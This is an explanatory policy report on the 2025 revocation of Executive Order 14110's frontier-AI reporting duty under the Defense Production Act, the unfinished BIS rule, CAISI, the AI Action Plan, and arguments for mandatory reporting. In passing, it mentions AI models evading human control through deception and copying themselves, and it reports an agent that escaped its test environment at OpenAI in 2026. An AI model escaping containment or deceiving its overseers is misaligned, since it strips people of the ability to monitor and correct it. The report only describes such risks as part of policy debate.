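# The 2025 revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the US AI policy that replaced it

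## What Executive Order 14110 required and how it was revoked

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, such as writing guidance and commissioning studies, but Section 4.2 required private companies that developed the largest AI models or owned the largest computing clusters to report to the Department of Commerce on what they were building. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and his administration later adopted a policy of removing rules and relying on voluntary cooperation with developers. The revocation left open how the government would learn about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, while companies were still training them.

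An executive order directs federal agencies. It can impose requirements on private companies only where a statute gives the President that authority. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for its reporting requirement.

### The information power in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to let the President direct industry for national defense. Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to fix prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The three surviving titles include section 705, which lets the President demand information.

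The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, quoted the section at length in a Federal Register notice (2024). The section lets the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, order a company to keep records, inspect its premises or take sworn testimony. The demand must be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, and administering it includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. The earlier Executive Order 13603 had passed this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS. The bureau's surveys ordinarily cover topics like employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. The answers are confidential, and the Act forbids publishing them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense.

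BIS had to tie each question to the industrial base because Section 705 does not authorize general inquiries into AI safety. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would build the new models into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply them. It added that the military could not rely on models that were erratic or easy to hack, and that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used the same technology. The argument is easiest to accept for questions about supply, which resemble a survey of any other defense input. The case for collecting the results of bioweapons tests depends mostly on the point about adversaries, which is less closely tied to industrial capacity.

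### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first was companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. The second was any person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster.

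The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities met the definition even if safeguards were meant to keep ordinary users from using them.

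Developers had to give the government information on an ongoing basis about three matters:

- their current and planned training runs (the computing process that builds a model from data), including the physical and digital security around them;
- who owned and held the model weights, the numerical parameters that result from training, and how the company protected them from theft;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

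The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run for these dangers: biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim duty required only disclosure, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to give. Section 4.2(a) did not allow Commerce to stop a training run or delay a release.

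Cluster owners had less to report: that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

### The thresholds

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not yet exist. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for the duty, and set compute thresholds to apply until Commerce did so. The duty covered any model trained using more than 10^26 operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered any cluster that was housed in a single datacenter, was linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

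The figures for models and clusters fit together, as a short calculation shows. A cluster at exactly the threshold performs at most 10^20 operations each second. To reach 10^26 it needs

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. No real cluster sustains its theoretical peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent utilisation the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. So the smallest cluster that its owner had to report could, in about a month, train the smallest general model that its developer had to report. The same cluster would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes at peak speed, or about 42 minutes at 40 per cent.

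BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, and wrote that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

### From the 2024 survey to the proposed rule

BIS first demanded information on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described this as a "pilot survey". Companies responded, but the order called for information on an ongoing basis, so BIS sought a standing rule. It announced a proposal on 9 September 2024, published it two days later and took public comments until 11 October.

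Under the proposal, a company would check each quarter whether it had any "applicable activities", meaning a training run or a new cluster above the thresholds, under way or planned for the next six months. If so, it would email BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to fill any gaps in its filing and seven days to answer any follow-up question. A company that had reported once but had nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop contacting BIS.

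The six-month outlook mattered because a training run of about a month can begin and end between two quarterly reporting dates. With reports on past activity alone, BIS would have learned about such a model only after it was complete.

BIS kept the order's list of topics but added an open-ended one covering any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities that raised national security concerns. It also counted later fine-tuning as training. The thresholds changed mainly for clusters.

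| | Order of October 2023 | BIS proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same figure, moved to a separate survey |
| Cluster: peak speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, measured "without sparsity" |
| Cluster: network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
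| Cluster: location | A single datacenter | No condition |

The higher network speed would have excluded some slower clusters. Dropping the single-datacenter condition would have broadened coverage, since machines spread over several buildings could count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. BIS used "without sparsity" to clarify that owners should not use the higher nominal speeds that chips can reach by skipping zeros in a calculation.

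The reporting burden would have been small by industry standards. BIS estimated it at 5,000 hours a year across all newly reporting companies, or roughly 330 hours each if there were fifteen. BIS had not finalized the proposed rule when the Biden administration ended, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory. The January 2024 survey is the only collection that BIS described in its Federal Register notice.

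### The separate plan for cloud providers

A foreign developer can rent American computing power without owning a cluster or having an office in the United States. Sections 4.2(c) to (e) of the order therefore required the Commerce Department to propose regulations under which American cloud providers would report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The report had to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. It did not have to include test results or security measures, which a cloud provider would usually not know.

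The plan also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. Providers would have to cut off any reseller that did not pass on the same information about its own customers. Further regulations would require resellers to verify those customers' identities and record their names, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. The order's interim test again used 10^26 operations, but here the model also had to be trained on a cluster that met the order's definition.

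This plan rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than the DPA. The 1977 act lets the President regulate dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. The relevant emergency, over malicious cyber activity, was declared in Executive Order 13694 of April 2015, which Biden's order amended.

### The revocation, step by step

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 by signing the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Section 2 revoked 78 orders and memoranda of the previous administration, on subjects from border policy to offshore drilling, with the AI order listed as item (ggg). In the opening section, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason specific to AI; the administration set out its reasons elsewhere.

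Revoking an order does not by itself undo agency actions already taken under it. Section 3 therefore required the directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review all federal actions taken under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

Three days later Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which dealt only with AI. Section 5 required three presidential advisers (for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security) to immediately review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify actions that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The agencies responsible then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Until the changes were final, they had to grant every exemption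 the existing rules allowed. Section 4 required an action plan within 180 days, by 22 July 2025.

Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, though the revocation is often wrongly attributed to Executive Order 14179. The purpose section of Executive Order 14179 states that "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no clause in the order revokes the Biden order, and section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which treats the revocation as already complete. Trump reported that Executive Order 14148 had revoked it in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, which Congress printed as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the same account.

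Trump's letter notified Congress that he had revoked Biden's order. It cited two emergency-powers statutes because the order had amended the 2015 cyber emergency. The revocation ended the instruction to make cloud providers report foreign customers, but the emergency on which that instruction had rested remained in effect, as Trump noted in the letter.

### What became of the proposed rule

BIS left its proposal unfinished but did not withdraw it during at least the first eight months of the new administration. The federal regulatory agenda lists the rules each agency is working on. In September, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) showed that the spring 2025 edition still included the AI reporting rule, under its 2024 title, at the final rule stage. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed two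 international trade rules that Commerce had withdrawn, and the AI proposal was not one of them.

A second official list is consistent with this. The proposal's identifying number does not appear among the Commerce entries in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform Report*, which covers deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025. This is weaker evidence, because withdrawing a rule that had never taken effect might not have counted as such an action. An agenda entry is also not good evidence that anyone at BIS was still working on the rule, and the bureau may have dropped it by the time the government released its 2026 agenda that July. Whether the rule was unfinished or withdrawn made no practical difference to companies, because it imposed no obligations either way.

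BIS could, in principle, have finished the rule without Biden's order. Its notice cited as authority the DPA, the older order that delegated the Act's powers to Commerce, and Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked only the last of these in January 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Executive Order 14148 expressly left intact the authority that the law gives to departments. BIS was no longer instructed to collect information from AI developers, but it still had the power to do so and could have sent them another mandatory survey.

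The administration also had no general objection to using the Defense Production Act (DPA). *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the administration invoked the DPA for several goals, including domestic mineral and energy production.

The power's weak point is its expiry date. Congress has to renew most of the DPA periodically, and it let most of the Act's authorities lapse on 30 September 2025, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent provisions, and section 705 is not among them. For some weeks that autumn, therefore, the President could not have used section 705 to demand information from an AI company. Congress revived the Act in November 2025 until 30 January 2026, and in December extended it to 30 September 2026,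 according to the updated Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December 2026, according to the text in Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years. In the first week of December 2026, the power behind the old reporting duty was still in force, but it was due to expire within days unless Congress renewed it again.

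## Why the administration ended the reporting duty, and what it proposed instead

The Trump administration's official complaint about Executive Order 14110 concerned barriers and burdens in general. The administration did not cite reporting under the DPA as a reason for revoking the order, either in its two orders of January 2025 or in the fact sheet it published with the second. Politicians and allied commentators gave further reasons, though many of these were about speech and ideology rather than training runs.

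### The stated reasons

Executive Order 14148 contains no argument about AI. In Executive Order 14179, the White House referred to existing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It went further in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), accusing Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and of placing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. The reporting duty was probably among those requirements, because section 4.2 was the part of Executive Order 14110 that made direct demands on AI developers. But the White House listed no specific requirements, gave no estimate of cost and named no project that the order had delayed. It also credited the wrong order with the revocation,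 which may explain why so many later accounts do the same.

Trump had been promising the revocation for more than a year. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised both to revoke the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, as Lovelace (2024) reported in The Washington Times. The Republican Party (2024) put the pledge to revoke the order in its platform in July 2024, calling the order "dangerous" and saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The White House reused part of the platform's sentence almost word for word in the fact sheet.

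Vice President JD Vance made the economic argument at greater length at a Paris summit in February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents. He was partly addressing foreign governments, and his examples of onerous rules included two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR privacy regulation.

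Allies outside the administration objected to the order for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the White House should not have made "AI laws by executive decree", according to the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. A columnist at TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, wanted Trump to ban the order's equity, climate and "AI safety" goals, and suggested using Senator Ted Cruz's amendment aimed at diversity and equity standards as a model. Business groups focused on other issues when they endorsed the administration's later AI plan. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, praised efforts on infrastructure, permitting and the workforce, according to a list of endorsements that the American Presidency Project republished.

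Officials mostly did not spell out the case against the reporting duty itself. It consists of four objections: that the DPA was the wrong law, that reports would expose trade secrets, that reporting would grow into licensing, and that delay would help China. Each objection also includes a complaint about cost.

### Whether the DPA reached this far

The DPA dates from the Korean War, and a company's report on how its model behaved in a safety test seems to have little to do with supplying an army. Critics could fairly suspect that the Biden administration used this emergency statute because Congress had not passed a law on AI.

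The Act's wording is broader than this history suggests. Section 705 lets the President decide what information is needed, and Congress added its explicit mention of industrial studies in 2003. The Act's definition of national defense, which BIS quoted in its Federal Register notice, includes energy production, homeland security and space. Presidents have also used the Act outside wartime. In March 2020, Trump delegated powers from the same title as section 705 to the health secretary to address hoarding of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

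BIS could also point to its earlier use of section 705 to survey industries at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies, partly to find out where manufacturing capacity was shrinking. It planned to collect the AI reports under the paperwork clearance it already held for those surveys. Some of the surveys had included a few non-standard questions suited to the industry, so the AI questionnaire was a large extension of an existing programme.

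The objection is stronger against the form of the proposed rule. Section 705 requires that a competent authority first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and that the government make sure no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A survey with a fixed list of questions easily meets the first requirement. But BIS proposed to question the same companies every quarter, with no end date, on topics that "may not be limited to" the ones it listed, and a company could have argued that such an inquiry had no defined scope. On the second requirement, it could have argued that another part of the Commerce Department had arrangements from August 2024 to test two leading developers' models, although those tests would not have covered the two developers' future training runs or anyone else's models.

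Companies answered the 2024 survey and the rule never took effect, so courts had little chance to settle the matter. On the text alone, BIS had a reasonable case for asking who was training large models, on what machines and with what security, but a weaker case for asking the open-ended questions.

The President holds the information power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On that wording, the power could have survived the Act's lapse in autumn 2025 and could survive a lapse after 11 December 2026. But the Code also marks section 705, which grants this power, as subject to termination, and the two provisions are hard to reconcile. It is therefore unclear whether the power survives a lapse, and a company that received a demand during one would have had grounds to contest it.

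### Cost and secrecy

The administration's complaint about burden is hard to reconcile with the only official figures. BIS estimated that reporting would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs across the industry. At an assumed $300 an hour for lawyers and engineers, that is $1.5 million a year. BIS had an interest in a low figure, and it expected that unless Commerce updated the thresholds, more companies would cross them as the technology advanced. Even if the estimate was ten times too low, the work would have occupied about 24 people full-time.

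Vance's point about incumbents also fits this duty badly. BIS described the companies above the thresholds as "well-resourced technology companies" and concluded that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses, here meaning firms with at most $47 million in annual revenue. A start-up or a graduate student could not have afforded a training run large enough to report, so if anything the duty burdened incumbents and spared their smaller rivals. Vance's argument works better against rules that apply to developers of every size.

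The objection about trade secrets is more serious. A list of planned training runs shows when a company expects its next model, and an account of how it guards its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

The DPA's confidentiality rule protects against disclosure by officials, who face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both if they wilfully break it. A company's staff face the same maximum penalty for wilfully refusing to answer. Such penalties deter leaks but do little against foreign hackers, who would have found the plans and defences of every leading American developer in one place. BIS could have reduced that risk by collecting less detail or by leaving the most sensitive records on company premises for inspection, which section 705 allows. Secrecy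 is thus a good reason to narrow the collection or protect it better, but a weaker reason to end it, particularly since the administration later asked companies for access to the models themselves, which is at least as sensitive, though companies could refuse.

### Licensing and competition with China

In January 2025 the administration attacked requirements that the Biden order imposed. In July it wrote in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is an objection to what the reports would lead to. Once officials know about a training run in advance and have test results suggesting that the model is dangerous, they will come under pressure to stop the run, and a duty to notify may become a duty to ask permission.

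BIS gave some support to the worry that reporting would lead to licensing. It wrote that the reports would help the government judge whether action was needed to make models safe and secure, and to ensure safeguards against theft and misuse. Commerce could also have changed the thresholds without going back to Congress, so the number of companies covered might have grown quickly. But section 705 only lets officials obtain information, so the government would have needed authority from some other law to license models. Reporting would still have made licensing easier to propose, because officials would have had evidence to cite, though the same evidence could have shown that licensing was unnecessary.

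The argument about China came mostly from the administration's allies. The Washington Examiner reported in 2024 that critics had warned the Biden order put American dominance over rivals like China at risk. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* later welcomed the administration's lighter approach. The argument is plausible for AI regulation as a whole, since rules that delay each American release by some months could matter when the leading developers are close together. But the reporting duty slowed companies only by the time their staff spent answering BIS. A company could start a run, finish it and release the model while its answers were still outstanding.

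The administration's own view of the competition also gives the government a reason to want information. Its July plan said that because American models were ahead, their dangers were likely an early sign of what foreign adversaries would soon have. The plan recommended collecting intelligence on foreign frontier projects with national security implications. It did not propose gathering information on domestic projects before their models existed.

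### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

For six months after revoking Executive Order 14110, the administration had stated its objection but had not offered a full replacement. Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies within days of the revocation. He called Executive Order 14179 a "placeholder" until the administration could develop a strategy.

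One piece of the earlier system, the AI Safety Institute, survived. It had opened in February 2024 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a result of the Biden order, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). In August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the company on research into evaluating them. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

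Under this arrangement, government scientists could run tests of their choosing on a model, including ones the company had not thought of or had preferred to skip. Under the DPA reporting duty, officials would have read a company's account of its own tests. In other respects the government would see less. Access began only when there was a model to test, while BIS wanted companies to report training runs up to six months in advance. Only two companies had signed the agreements, which were not legally binding.

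On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". No senior official came closer in these documents to criticising the Biden order's legal reasoning, although the remark concerned the institute and not the DPA.

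The new centre stayed inside NIST and became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. It was to reach "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The Commerce Department also told it to examine foreign systems, including searching adversaries' models for hidden backdoors, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The list of risks resembles the one in the Biden order but leaves out models that evade human control through deception. The list gives only examples, so CAISI could still study that danger, but the department did not direct it to do so.

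Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Both descriptions fit parts of the mandate. CAISI kept the 2024 method of testing models by agreement, but its work on foreign systems and regulation reflected the new administration's priorities. More important for the reporting duty, CAISI, like the institute before it, had no power to require companies to give it information.

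### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its full strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, David Sacks, its adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, wrote it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The plan has three pillars. The first, on accelerating innovation, covers deregulation, open models, and the use of AI in government and research. The second, on infrastructure, includes datacenters, chip factories, power supply and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers exports to allies, controls on exports to rivals, and the testing of frontier models.

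The document creates no obligations by itself. Its proposals appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. Several provisions overlap with subjects on which the Biden order had required reports.

| Subject | What the administration recommended | What this asked of developers |
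|---|---|---|
| National security testing | CAISI evaluates frontier models with other expert agencies | Voluntary partnership |
| Interpretability and control | A defense research programme and a hackathon for academics | Nothing |
| Evaluation methods | Guidelines for agencies, secure testbeds, regular meetings | Nothing compulsory |
| Incident response | AI added to response standards and federal playbooks | Cooperation and "responsible sharing" |
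| Protection against theft | Security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers | Cooperation |

CAISI was to evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with" their developers, drawing on agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It was to keep its tests up to date and, with other agencies, hire leading researchers to run them. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, praised this section but added that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did. It depended equally on developers' cooperation, because CAISI might be unable to examine a model if its owner declined to take part, however good its tests and staff were.

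In its research provisions, the administration acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It argued that this made advanced AI hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake. BIS had made almost the same point in 2024 to justify asking companies about reliability, but the administration now proposed research instead. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, would fund work on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), control systems, and robustness against deliberate attack. Separately, NIST and CAISI would publish guidance to help federal agencies test the systems they used, and researchers and officials would meet at least twice a year to compare methods. Such work could make future tests more informative, but the government would not learn from it which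 models were in training.

To prepare for AI incidents, the administration wanted NIST and CAISI to help industry include AI in the standards and equipment that emergency cybersecurity teams use. Federal response playbooks would require security chiefs to consult AI officials, and a new centre led by the Department of Homeland Security would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, looked forward to seeing this "incident visibility and response infrastructure" in place. But the administration did not propose requiring developers to report incidents, so what it learned about failures inside a company would depend on that company's willingness to share.

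In the plan, the administration did not restore the reports on planned or current training runs, even as a voluntary measure, and it did not ask cluster owners to report their machines. Its closest proposal on computing power was to explore location checks for advanced chips, but these were meant to find chips that had reached countries of concern. It mentioned the DPA only as a possible way to invest in manufacturing technology.

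Elsewhere in the same document, the administration was willing to set firm requirements for biosecurity. It recommended that every institution receiving federal research money be required to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". A condition on federal funding is easier to impose than a duty on private companies, because an institution can avoid it by giving up the money. Even so, the administration judged voluntary assurances insufficient for laboratories buying DNA, but proposed partnership with the developers of frontier models, which it thought might help people make biological weapons.

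## The case for a mandatory reporting duty

Many supporters of a reporting duty agree with the administration that frontier models could help people build weapons and that the government should test them. They disagree with it about how early the government needs to know about a model and whether companies will volunteer the important information. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". The government is responsible for national security, but most of the people who understand the models work for the developers. The study welcomes much of the administration's AI Action Plan.

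### Why release is too late

Defences take time to build, and if officials first hear of a dangerous capability on release day, attackers get it at the same time. Egan and colleagues describe how, in October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI protein-design tools could redesign toxins such as ricin to evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Microsoft worked with industry and government on patches, but some were still incomplete at the start of November. The case is good evidence that fixes are slow, but weaker evidence for requiring reports on the largest training runs, because the researchers used openly available design tools.

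Forecasts are a poor substitute for requiring developers to report planned training runs. In a survey that Egan and colleagues cite, most expert virologists predicted that no AI model would surpass a top virology team on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94 per cent of experts on the test and matched the best. Officials could not have predicted that score from a report on a planned training run either, but they would have known that a larger model was coming, and roughly when, in time to have testers and defences ready.

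Some dangers do not depend on a model's release. Thieves can steal model weights as soon as they exist. A developer can also use an unreleased model for its own coding and research, where a failure of control would do harm before any customer saw the model. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Their opinion does not prove that the models are dangerous, but if they are right, the models that officials most need to know about may never be released.

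In a 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security around its weights. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Under the old reporting duty, Anthropic would have had to tell the Commerce Department about both the planned run and the security measures.

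### When companies have something to hide

A company has little reason to withhold test results that show nothing alarming. Sharing alarming results with the government could delay a product or invite restrictions, so a company's willingness to share is likely to fall just as the information becomes more valuable. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to prove insufficient for this reason. Officials also cannot tell whether a company that stays silent under a voluntary scheme has nothing to report or is holding something back. Under a duty, a company that stays silent is asserting that it has nothing to report, and it can be punished if that is false.

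Their main example is Google, which agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on what its models could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month for a fuller safety evaluation. Competition can evidently weaken a voluntary commitment, though Google did eventually keep this one. The commitment concerned public reporting, so the delay does not show that Google withheld anything from the government.

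Amodei's argument is simpler. Even if most developers behave well, one that doesn't can put the public at risk. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises a similar concern about the voluntary testing that Trump set up in June 2026, under which a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections.

However, a reporting duty would not make companies candid. The Biden order relied on companies' own accounts of their tests, and penalties deter outright refusal better than they deter evasive answers. Anyone who distrusts voluntary disclosure therefore has reason to want inspections or outside evaluators as well, which would make the measure more burdensome.

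A reporting duty is a light burden because it forbids nothing. Egan and colleagues add that better information lets policymakers target real risks instead of imposing sweeping restrictions. They point to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which killed nobody but helped cause a halt of more than 30 years in American approvals for new reactors. On this view, reporting makes harsh regulation less likely, contrary to the administration's fear that it leads to licensing, because a government surprised by an accident is likely to regulate more harshly than one that saw it coming. The argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on the history of one industry.

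The CNAS study recommends that the White House science office and CAISI draw up a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing, to be used only if voluntary methods prove inadequate. Amodei, writing a year later, wants binding rules without that condition.

### The Defense Production Act or a new statute

The argument for using the Defense Production Act (DPA) is mostly practical. The power already exists, with confidentiality rules and penalties, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent its first survey within three months of Biden's order. Congress would need far longer to pass a law. The bureau's 2024 notice remains the main defence of the DPA as the legal basis. That defence has two weak points. The link between AI reporting and the industrial base is strained, and the Act expires periodically unless Congress renews it.

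Supporters of a statute point to 20 January 2025, when the new president revoked his predecessor's instruction to collect the reports with one signature. A later president could restore it just as easily, so a company planning several years ahead could not rely on either decision. A statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it or a court struck it down.

Congress can also do things that section 705 does not allow. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Egan and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers, who could reveal what a company had left out of a report. The Brennan Center also worries about arbitrary use of executive power, citing the Commerce Department's sudden restriction of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Companies have reason to prefer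 a statute too, if it defines what officials may ask for and how they may use the answers.

California passed a law in September 2025 that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to state emergency services and protect whistleblowers. Dean Ball, a former official in Trump's science office, called it "a kind of victory for sane, reasonable voices". Egan and colleagues still think the federal government should monitor for national security risks, because states lack the expertise.

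Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, could try to pass a federal statute, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Even if a statute became law, officials would have to be willing to enforce it, and BIS has already let a rule languish without withdrawing it. Commerce could collect reports under the DPA while Congress worked on a more durable statute, but this administration has shown no interest in collecting them.

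### The problem with compute thresholds

The compute threshold is the weakest part of the case. The threshold of 10^26 operations is based on how much computation went into training a model, but the government cares about what the model can do, and a model trained with less computation can be more capable than one trained with more.

One reason is that developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A model that takes 10^27 operations today could then be matched with 10^26 after

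*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years.

*t* is about 3.3 years if the requirement halves each year and about 2.1 years if it falls by two-thirds each year. These rates are only illustrative, but at either one, a fixed threshold would soon fail to cover new models as capable as the leading models of 2026.

Developers can also use more computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. BIS would have counted later fine-tuning toward the training total, but not this computation. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

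Defenders reply that a developer can calculate compute before the model exists, which is not true of any better measure. A company cannot, for example, test an untrained model for knowledge of bioweapons. Total compute is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the training run achieves, times the run's length, and a company has to plan all four before it starts.

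The threshold also only has to select which companies must answer questions, and the government can then use the answers to judge which models deserve attention. This is a good reply to the complaint that large models are often harmless, because a needless report only creates some paperwork. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that the threshold misses some capable models. Requiring reports on large computing clusters, whatever their use, would help a little, but neither rule would cover a capable model that a small firm trained on a modest cluster. A compute threshold is therefore better at warning of a new capability's first appearance, which is likely to come from one of the largest runs, than at tracking its later spread. The argument about preparation time depends mainly on the first appearance.

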